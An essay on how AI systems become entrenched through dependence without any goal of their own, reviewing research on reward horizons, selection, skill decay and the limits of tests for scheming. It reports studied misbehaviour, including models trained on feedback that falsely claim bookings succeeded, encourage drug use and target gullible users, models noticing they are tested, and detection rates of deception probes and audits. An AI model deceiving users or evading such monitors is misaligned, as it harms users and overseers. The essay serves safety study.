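# Monitoring for entrenchment when no AI system holds an entrenching goal

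## Dependence, entrenchment and the cost of switching a system off

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is entrenched when changing or removing it would be so expensive or disruptive that the people entitled to do so in practice cannot. A government department may hold the contract, the password and the legal right to end a service, and still be unable to end it because nobody on the staff remembers how to do the work by hand. Much research on AI safety concerns systems that resist shutdown, but a system can also become entrenched while doing what its owners asked of it. A test that looks for a hostile plan inside the system would not detect this kind of entrenchment.

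### Reliance, dependence and entrenchment

Reliance means acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, as a driver does when following a navigation app. Overreliance means relying on a system when its output is wrong or when one's own judgment would do better, as when the driver follows the app onto a flooded road. People slip into overreliance fairly easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. This tendency to trust automated output without enough scrutiny is usually called automation bias.

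Dependence is reliance that can no longer end without a serious loss of function. A driver who has forgotten the street plan depends on a navigation app, while one who uses it out of laziness merely relies on it. The two look alike until the phone stops working.

Dependence and entrenchment often occur together, but either can occur alone. A courier firm whose drivers cannot find their way unaided depends on navigation software, but if it could switch to a competitor's app within hours, no single app is entrenched. Conversely, a town council might sign a ten-year contract for an AI telephone service with a cancellation penalty larger than its annual budget. The service is entrenched because the council cannot get rid of it, but the council does not depend on it, because its clerks could still answer the phones as well as they ever did.

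The courier firm also shows why switching cost and shutdown cost need separate names. Switching cost is the cost of replacing one AI supplier or model with another. Shutdown cost is the cost of doing the task without any AI system, including the time needed to restore human capacity. The firm's switching cost is small, but its shutdown cost is large. A translation bureau that dismissed its translators three years ago can turn off its software immediately, but hiring and training replacements might take a year, and the work lost during that year is part of the shutdown cost.

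In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. They caution that handing over tasks does not by itself amount to a permanent loss of control, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On that view, how much work an AI system does matters less than whether these means of reversing the handover still work.

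An entrenching goal is an aim of becoming hard to remove that is represented in the system and guides its behaviour. For example, two offices might each have a manual for doing the work by hand that has become useless. In the first, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using software tools) deleted the key chapters because its planning linked a missing manual to its own continued operation. In the second, nobody has opened the manual for two years, and the rules have changed since. The shutdown cost may be the same in both offices, but only the first has a system with an entrenching goal.

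### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of how people across a whole civilisation could lose control the way the second office did. Kulveit and colleagues claim that incremental progress in AI could cause humans to permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and states, without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. Most accounts of catastrophic AI risk instead describe deliberate misuse or a fairly sudden seizure of control by AI systems.

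Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well. Part of the answer is that people control them explicitly, because they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The other part is implicit. These systems have never been able to run without human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this second support is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

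Taxation is their clearest illustration. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate and listen to them. Governments that depend on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and political scientists have long described such "rentier states" as more independent of their populations. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. The economy also depends on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and pay for labour around 60%, so people both make and buy most of what the economy produces. If AI labour displaced human labour, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence over production through what they buy.

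Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to check another, for instance by having the state tax AI firms and support displaced workers, only shifts the burden from one system to the other. Citizens would then live on payments from a state that no longer needed their work or taxes, which would give the state leverage over them. People could end up relatively disempowered, growing richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolutely disempowered, struggling to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

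None of this requires what they call "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". They conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the drift can happen while every system meets the goals its operators set.

The argument relies on economic reasoning and historical analogy and includes no measurements of the process itself. The final steps, from lost influence to permanent disempowerment and perhaps extinction, are the most speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the proposed mechanism. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, connects the argument to the disempowerment of individual users in particular situations, which is smaller in scale and easier to observe. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete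 directly with autonomous agents. If the people in those teams have already given up much of their own judgment and the teams still outcompete unaided workers, important work could drift from human values at that earlier stage.

Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction. They call it *active* loss of control when AI systems undermine human oversight, and *passive* loss of control when broad adoption undermines it through over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions. Their chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind and mentions the passive kind in a footnote, which suggests that most of the testing effort has gone into the active kind.

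Entrenchment is narrower than disempowerment. An office can be unable to remove one AI system while everyone who works there keeps the vote, a salary and plenty of influence elsewhere. Both involve a loss of reversibility. Kulveit and colleagues fear that gradual disempowerment would disable the ordinary means of correcting course, and entrenchment is the same failure within a single organisation.

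### What training by reward does

Whether a system has an entrenching goal depends on what its training produced. Developers first train a language model, an AI system that works with text, on an enormous quantity of writing. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model has picked up the patterns in that writing. Developers then refine the model, and one of the main techniques is reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalizes those they don't. The reward is only a number, used to adjust the weights so that the kinds of output that scored well become more likely.

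*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to score a system's outputs without asking a person to judge every one. Users give feedback on some of the system's behaviour. A second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback what users approve of and then scores the system throughout training.

Many tasks pay off late, which raises what researchers call the credit assignment problem: which of the earlier actions deserves credit for the result? Of two hundred moves in a game of Go, which ones won it? A standard approach is to train the system to maximise a sum of present and future rewards in which later ones count for less:

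$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (where $0 \le \gamma < 1$) sets how much later rewards count. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, an action that earns little now can still be the best choice if it leads to larger rewards later. When $\gamma = 0$, every term after the first is zero, so training maximises only the immediate reward. A system trained this way is a myopic learner.

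For a chatbot, one step might be one answer, and the reward might be a user's rating of it. If training is myopic, it doesn't reward an answer for bringing the user back tomorrow or leaving them less able to cope alone, so the system has no incentive to cultivate dependence as a means to later reward. Dependence may still develop as a by-product of answers that people like.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI adviser that can only give advice, to a person who is free to ignore it. The adviser's messages change the share of the person's behaviour that follows its advice, so that use deepens reliance over time. The adviser earns a reward for approval in each round. In one worked example, the adviser that maximises total reward never cultivates reliance when a session lasts fifteen rounds, but does when it lasts sixteen.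 The same reward for approval can therefore be harmless over one horizon and encourage dependence over a slightly longer one. The result concerns an idealised adviser and does not show that any chatbot on the market behaves this way.

### Looking for hidden goals

Training can also leave a model with aims that nobody chose. Safety researchers worry most about scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the system's overseers would reject. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers now run evaluations to check whether a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with their intentions.

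Such evaluations are harder to trust when a system has situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, including the fact that it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. Bengio and colleagues reproduce written reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 model, during evaluations, raises the possibility that the task is a test.

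Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's inner workings. Researchers in the field examine a model's internal components for signs of concerning behaviour, so they do not have to rely on its outward behaviour. An intent test is any evaluation or interpretability method that looks for goals, plans or deception in a model.

### Three places to look

What should a monitor watch when no person or AI system intends the dependence? The monitor might be a regulator, an auditor or an organisation's own management.

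In a hypothetical benefits office, 40 caseworkers each process 250 claims a month, 10,000 in all. The office adopts an AI agent to process the claims, which keep arriving at the same rate. At the start, all 40 caseworkers can work unaided. As people retire, fall out of practice or join without learning the old procedure, that number falls evenly to 20 by month 12 and then to 5 by month 24. The director wanted shorter waiting times, the supplier wanted a satisfied customer, and the agent has no entrenching goal.

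A monitor could examine the model for *intent* by checking whether anything inside the agent represents the aim of becoming hard to remove. In this office, a perfect intent test would correctly find no such aim in either month 1 or month 24.

An incentive audit could examine the training objective to establish whether it rewards effects such as user reliance, regardless of what the model represents. The auditor would want to know, for instance, whether training rewarded the agent each time a caseworker accepted a draft decision unchanged, and over how long a period it added up those rewards.

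Monitoring could instead measure outcomes, meaning the state of users, organisations or markets. One outcome metric is the number of caseworkers who can still decide a claim without the agent. In the example, this is the only one of these checks certain to detect the change.

Intent and incentive are easy to confuse, but an agent can learn a goal that its reward function does not specify. Leike and colleagues expected that anyone who understood the reward function would know what an agent was optimising for. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment that shows why this can fail. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there. An audit of the objective can therefore miss a goal the model has learned. A test of intent can also miss a reward that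 encourages reliance.

Outcome metrics have the opposite weakness, because they don't identify the cause. An office could count five capable caseworkers whether the agent schemed, the reward favoured reliance or the staff retired. The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the agent is scheming, the office needs to contain or replace it. If the staff are out of practice, they need claims to decide by hand.

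Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among their proposed responses. Most of the measures they suggest track outcomes, such as the share of GDP attributable to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. They leave open how to tell AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. The benefits office has the same difficulty in month 12, since a fall from 40 to 20 could be an early warning or a harmless change in how the work gets done.

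## How dependence grows when no system aims at it

Nobody in the benefits office wanted the number of capable caseworkers to fall from 40 to 5, but it could have happened in at least three ways. The agent's training may have rewarded whatever pleased people at the time. The supplier may have kept the versions of the agent that customers came back to. Or, because the agent worked well, the caseworkers may have stopped practising and the director may have stopped replacing those who left. All three can happen at once, but each leaves different evidence, most of it outside the model.

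### Immediate reward

Suppose an assistant helps people with spreadsheets, and its training reward is the rating from 1 to 5 that a user gives each answer. When a user asks for a formula, the assistant can either write it or teach the user to write it. Finished formulas get an average rating of 4.4, while lessons get 4.0 because they take longer and most people who ask for a formula just want the formula. The assistant is a myopic learner, so only those two averages matter, and training makes finished formulas more common.

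A user who could once write half of her own formulas now gets a finished one every week, and after a year she can write hardly any. The comparison between doing and teaching left out this loss because the reward doesn't cover later months. But the loss can still affect later training. If she now finds lessons hard to follow and rates them 3.5, the gap between her ratings for doing and teaching grows from 0.4 to 0.9, and her newer ratings train the assistant more strongly to do the work for her.

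A longer horizon would not necessarily help her. People who have learned to write formulas ask for fewer of them, so if an assistant is scored on its total ratings over a year, teaching gets it a lower rating today and fewer ratings afterwards. In Oberman's model, too, a longer session made cultivating reliance worthwhile.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out more generally how the horizon affects influence. Reinforcement learning usually gives a person one fixed reward function, but they let it vary with the person's "cognitive state" (preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement), which the system's actions can change. On their definition, a system influences someone when the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing.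 An incentive for influence exists when every optimal policy has that effect.

In one example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it converts him, and each later one scores +100. Converting Bob produces a net gain only over three steps or more, so a myopic recommender wouldn't show him the theories. In another example, clickbait earns a high reward now but leaves the user disillusioned later. A recommender with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives for influence and creates others. An assistant that writes a user's formulas for her is also rewarded immediately, so making it myopic doesn't remove the incentive. This behavior is harder to correct than clickbait, though, because the user may never become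 disillusioned.

Carroll and colleagues' examples are small enough to solve by hand. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained real language models on the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. The conversations covered four settings, which were therapy-style talk, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. Each conversation lasted one or two turns, and there were about 128,000 starting points. The same Llama model played the users in all but one setting, where the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because it was more realistic. In each round, they trained the model on the answers that drew strong approval or disapproval, then had the updated model talk to the users again.

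When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool returned an error. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use when users wanted encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only a minority of the therapy users exploitable, and gave that minority backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else.

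Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often showed little change, and they showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% exploitable users. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Having a second model veto harmful examples stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

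This training did leave a trace. When Williams and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own good. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, an intent test would have something to detect here, because the best-scoring behaviour required telling one kind of user from another. The spreadsheet assistant doesn't need to make that distinction, and training leaves only a tendency to finish the job in its weights, which looks like ordinary helpfulness.

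The 2024 experiments used simulated users and small models that are now old, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results. Studies with real people have since supplied some of the missing evidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In two experiments with a combined 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, close to the invented gap between 4.4 and 4.0. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, although it had left them less inclined to repair the conflict they were discussing. These are intentions stated after one session, so they don't establish that anyone became dependent, but they suggest that rewarding immediate approval would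 favour an adviser that people want to return to.

### Selection outside the learner

A developer who tests two versions of a product for three months and keeps the one with more returning customers is selecting for effects over those three months, even if each version was trained only on immediate ratings. After ten releases chosen this way, the product may have traits that keep customers coming back, though its training never rewarded it for that.

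Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated the effect on a small scale in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender causes one if it drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which also improves its accuracy. They call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learner would not come to act on it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* otherwise. Incentives to change tomorrow's users should be hidden from a myopic learner, and they built two very simple "unit tests" to check whether they are.

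In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess is zero for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them stops the other from varying on the next step, which makes it easier to predict. A learner fails the test if it gives up accuracy now for an easier task later.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

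| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward on the current step by half a point and lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. A learner with $\gamma = 0$ should therefore defect every time. Defecting counts as a pass here because it means the learner is ignoring the future, as intended.

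Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, and slightly alters the training settings. With large populations, the learners often failed. A learner that always defects gets a reward of −0.5 per step and one that always cooperates gets 0, so the outer loop copies the cooperators, even though each learner's own training still favours defection. The policy in this test is a single adjustable number, the probability of defecting, so it is too simple to contain a plan. Someone who inspected that number would learn that the system cooperates, but would have to look at the copying rule to find out why.

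Failures also occurred when the outer loop acted after every step, so a longer time scale cannot explain those failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method was picking up a correlation between cooperation and good conditions, which arises because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago. A different algorithm with no outer loop made the same mistake, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Setting $\gamma$ to zero evidently does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

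The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperators no longer have an advantage in the ranking. This reduced failures to near the ordinary level in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work well in a simulated news service where showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Selection among 20 recommenders raised accuracy sooner but also made the readership and its interests change faster. Krueger and colleagues had built this drift into the simulation, so they showed only that selection sped it up. Real markets are even less favourable, because a supplier usually keeps the customers whose habits its product has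 shaped.

A commercial version of this arrangement appeared five years later. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users attach to about one message in a thousand. A reward model predicted the chance that a response would receive a heart, so the reward concerned one message at a time. But retention influenced the choice of signal. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly linked to whether new users were still active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. They also recommend using the reward model, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. Its scores had correlated at 0.95 with actual changes in reactions across ten earlier versions.

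In live tests, a moderate weight on hearts raised the reaction rate by 9.7% and a heavier weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also began to say goodbye unnecessarily, because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of the most heavily optimised model's responses, up from 0.72% before. Han and colleagues chose hearts for their link to retention, but the resulting model sometimes ended conversations early, so it is risky to assume too much about what optimising a proxy will do.

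Competition can also select for traits that nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and trained them on whatever the majority preferred. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the large percentage increases started from a small base. In one case, disinformation in social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, while with the other model it fell. The experiment measured deception rather than dependence, but dependence can spread in the same way, by accompanying what the audience chose.

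Some companies now optimize for retention directly instead of leaving it to selection. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, added signals of longer-term engagement to its recommender's rewards. The change improved retention-related measures in live experiments, and Pinterest has deployed it on several parts of the site. An auditor could find that incentive by reading the objective. If a developer instead keeps whichever version retained more users, the auditor would need the test results and release decisions, because the model would have the trait that retained users, perhaps warmth or a readiness to agree, but no record of why it was selected.

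### People and organisations adapt

Suppose the supplier froze the agent's weights on the day the benefits office bought it, so that neither training nor selection could change it. The caseworkers could still lose their skill. They hand over the routine claims first, find that the agent's drafts are right, and then hand over harder ones. With less practice they become slower, which makes the agent look better by comparison. The director sees claims going out on time and leaves vacancies unfilled. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes the same pattern in medical training, where learners' acts of delegation may each be reasonable but together erode their skill.

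Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put this loop into two equations. A person has skill $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and delegates a share $p$ of their tasks to an AI system whose own skill, $\theta_a$, never changes:

$$\dot{\theta} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\dot{p} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

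The dots mean rates of change. In the first equation, practice on the tasks the person keeps raises skill, and delegation lets skill decay at a rate set by $\Delta$. The second equation describes habit. The squared terms are the expected losses from working alone and from using the AI, so people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly they adjust.

If the delegated share of work $p$ stays fixed, skill settles at one level. With $\Delta = 2$, someone who always delegates a fifth of their work ends up at a skill of about 0.67. If $p$ responds to performance, no intermediate skill level is stable. The person drifts towards either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation, and a small difference at the start can decide which. With $\theta_a = 0.5$, the unstable balance point between these outcomes is a skill of 0.5 and a delegated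 share of one third. A more capable AI makes more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. It also prolongs the period in which delegation looks like a success, even where the person eventually performs worse than they would have without AI.

Huang and Vishnoi present their model as qualitative and have not calibrated it to human behaviour. Few real workers will reach either extreme. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that more AI assistance lowers the long-run distribution of skill. That result follows rather directly from the paper's assumption that AI assistance and human effort are perfect substitutes. The feedback in Huang and Vishnoi's model is more informative because it explains how two people with the same tool could reach such different outcomes.

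Organisations have their own reasons to let workers' skills decline. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI system outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Keeping workers involved lowers current output but preserves the skill needed when the system fails. A profit-maximising firm therefore pays for some reserve skill, but one reason to pay for it weakens as failures become rarer. Skilled workers can also leave, and the firm loses what it invested in them. Even when two firms are identical, one may leave the training to the other and hire from their shared labour pool.

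In the same model, firms counteract dependence if workers strongly prefer jobs that teach them something, because they compete for those workers by keeping them involved in the work. Firms do this mainly for workers whose skill is already close to the AI's, and the least skilled may get less practice than before. The model is theoretical, but Singh and colleagues cite studies of programming, schooling and colonoscopy in which people did worse without AI after working with it for a period.

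None of this leaves a trace in the model. The frozen agent's weights are identical in month 1 and month 24, but the caseworkers' speed, the staff list and the age of the manual have changed. Even perfect control over training incentives would not prevent dependence from growing. Krueger and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

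### Does lasting entrenchment need foresight?

A sceptic could accept all three mechanisms and still doubt that they produce anything lasting. Eventually somebody, such as a new director, a regulator or a cheaper competitor, will want the system gone. A system that plans could make itself hard to replace before then and change tactics when one approach fails, but dependence that arises as a by-product involves no such preparation or adjustment. Carroll and colleagues' analysis partly supports this objection, since an agent whose training horizon is shorter than $N$ steps cannot, during training, carry out any form of influence that needs at least $N$ steps. Resistance has also sometimes come quickly and worked. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model within days in 2025, and Han and colleagues noticed the needless goodbyes and limited the weight on hearts.

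In both cases, however, the fault was easy to see. Dependence usually grows while the system is doing its job, when few people have a reason to resist. The spreadsheet user, for example, likes her finished formulas. Huang and Vishnoi's result matters here because the gains come first and can hide the loss for a long time. By the time somebody wants to remove the agent, the office may have five people who can decide a claim and 10,000 claims arriving every month. The disruption from shutting the agent down is then enough to prevent its removal, without the agent having to outmanoeuvre anyone.

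The reply is convincing when losses are slow and the service keeps working. It is much weaker when the harm shows early or the people in charge are willing to pay to reverse it. An office could probably keep its skills by making every caseworker decide ten claims a week by hand, and an agent without an entrenching goal would do nothing to stop it. But the director would have to order this in month 3, when the agent is working well and the exercise looks like a waste of staff time.

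## What tests for hidden goals can and cannot detect

Before she spends staff time on deciding claims by hand, the director might ask the supplier whether the agent is safe. Suppose the supplier sends her a report showing that the agent passed every available test for scheming. How far that should reassure her depends on a short argument:

1. Intent tests detect goals, plans or deception represented in a model.
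2. Dependence on a model can grow when the model contains none of these.
3. A clean result on an intent test therefore does not show that dependence is absent.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the first premise needs some correction. Intent tests miss some hidden goals, and a few also detect habits that involve no goal.

### What the tests measure

A behavioural evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could work against its overseers and records whether it does. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, which runs such evaluations, focuses on whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. It wants developers to be able to make four statements: training did not reward subversion, strong evaluations found no propensity for it, the model never attempted it during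 use inside the company, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. In month 24 the supplier could truthfully make all four statements about the benefits office's agent, even though only five caseworkers could still decide a benefits claim without it.

*SchemeArena* (2026) tests separately whether agents scheme of their own accord and whether they succeed when given guidance, because a model may be inclined to scheme but unable to do it well, or the reverse. It also compares what agents write in their reasoning with what they do, since either could show signs of scheming when the other does not.

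In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) test only for two abilities that they consider prerequisites for scheming, situational awareness and stealth (the ability to reason about oversight and get around it). They argue that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in deployment. The office's agent might fail every test and still draft 10,000 good decisions a month, and the caseworkers come to depend on those good drafts.

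OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports a much larger behavioural test, which simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra produced roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar simulation of the office's claims should produce few flags or none, because writing a correct draft is not misbehaviour, even if the caseworker who accepts it has accepted the last thousand without reading them.

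Clean behavioural results are also weaker evidence than they look. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered it fully and had results that would generalise to real deployment. None of the studies scored high on generalising. The paper concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability.

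That review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and later models may be harder to test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. Even with better tests, Uuk and colleagues would have missed the benefits office, because they left passive loss of control out of their scope.

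Other intent tests look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to estimate whether some property is present. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes for three kinds of deceptive behaviour in agents: falsification, concealment and equivocation. The researchers fed records of agents' work through GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model, and applied the probes to its activations. When the records came from Google's Gemini, the probes measured how GLM-4.7-Flash processed Gemini's work and could not measure Gemini's own internal state.

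On the Gemini records, the falsification probe scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means it would rank a random example of falsification as more suspicious than a random harmless one about 98% of the time. But a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%.

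If the benefits office's agent handled each of the 10,000 monthly claims in one turn, a 2% false alarm rate would mean about 200 false alarms a month, nearly a full caseload for one caseworker. Since this agent falsifies nothing, every alarm would be false, and lowering the threshold to catch more deception would only produce more false alarms.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a human or automated monitor can read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of how useful that text is. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. Neither establishes faithfulness, meaning that the text reflects how the model really reached its answer. The reasoning of the agent in the benefits office could be legible,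 complete and faithful. It would concern income limits and missing documents, and a monitor would correctly find nothing wrong with it.

This kind of monitoring may be getting less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, although it did better on alignment tests overall. According to the news site Transformer, the company also wrote that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

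*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause of the problem, training on a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants. An example would be rewarding drafts that caseworkers accept instead of drafts that are right. This mistake might therefore both encourage reliance on the agent and make its reasoning less informative.

Audits for hidden objectives are more open-ended, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted the behaviours themselves so that they could score the auditors. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, using two methods to plant the behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess it. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses, and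 a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which had a helper model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2%. In all these runs, the investigator knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a commercial product would not know.

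An audit of the office's agent would also end with ten guesses, all about the agent. They could not include the fact that only five people can still decide a claim, because that fact concerns the staff.

### Dependence without a goal

Most of the support for the second premise comes from reasoning about organisations. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Phuong and colleagues' argument and looked for ways a model used inside Google DeepMind could contribute to severe harm. One of these requires no misaligned model. Teams first give an AI system low-risk jobs such as writing unit tests and documentation. Because its work is good, they grant it more autonomy and check it less. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and the staff no longer understand the code well enough to notice when something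 has gone wrong.

Barrett and colleagues call this a functional loss of control and note that it can happen with a fully aligned model. The only ability the model strictly needs is agency, the capacity to act autonomously, which developers build in because customers want it. The tests for stealth and situational awareness could therefore detect nothing while this was happening. Barrett and colleagues rate such scenarios as highly plausible where oversight is weak, but they did not measure any drift at Google DeepMind. They had little contact with the company and worked partly by group brainstorming, so the rating is an informed judgement about how organisations tend to drift.

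*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, an organisation that cuts staff because it wrongly expects AI to replace them has fewer people who can intervene.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to companies and armed forces, where AI-run operations set a pace that people can match only by using more AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. Both papers describe dependence as the result of decisions that people had ordinary reasons to make, though neither adds a measurement.

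*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume people will never challenge the AI systems. That objection is serious for a forecast about a whole civilisation, where somebody probably would challenge them. But the second premise requires only that dependence can grow without a goal, so it would hold if a single office failed to object in time.

How much a clean result should reassure a director depends on how often offices become dependent on agents that have no entrenching goal. Suppose 300 of 1,000 offices have become dependent on their agents. In 30 of those 300, the agent has an entrenching goal, and no agent elsewhere has one. A perfect intent test flags 30 offices and clears 970. Of the cleared offices, 270 are dependent, which is 28%, compared with 30% of all offices. A director who learns that her agent has passed should therefore be only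 slightly less worried.

Now suppose that 270 of the 300 dependent offices have an agent with an entrenching goal. The same test clears 730 offices, and only 30 of them, about 4%, are dependent. A pass would then be strong evidence that an office is not dependent. The argument is valid in both cases, but it matters in practice only when most dependence arises without an entrenching goal. The evidence on immediate reward, selection and human adaptation suggests this is likely for systems now in ordinary use, though it doesn't provide a percentage.

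### Habits that involve no plan

An interpretability researcher could accept all of this and still think it is too early to give up on her methods. An agent without a plan may still have a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users or to discourage them from learning to do the work themselves. That disposition has to be stored somewhere in the weights, and researchers might be able to find it there. If so, developers could detect much of what current tests miss by testing for such dispositions too.

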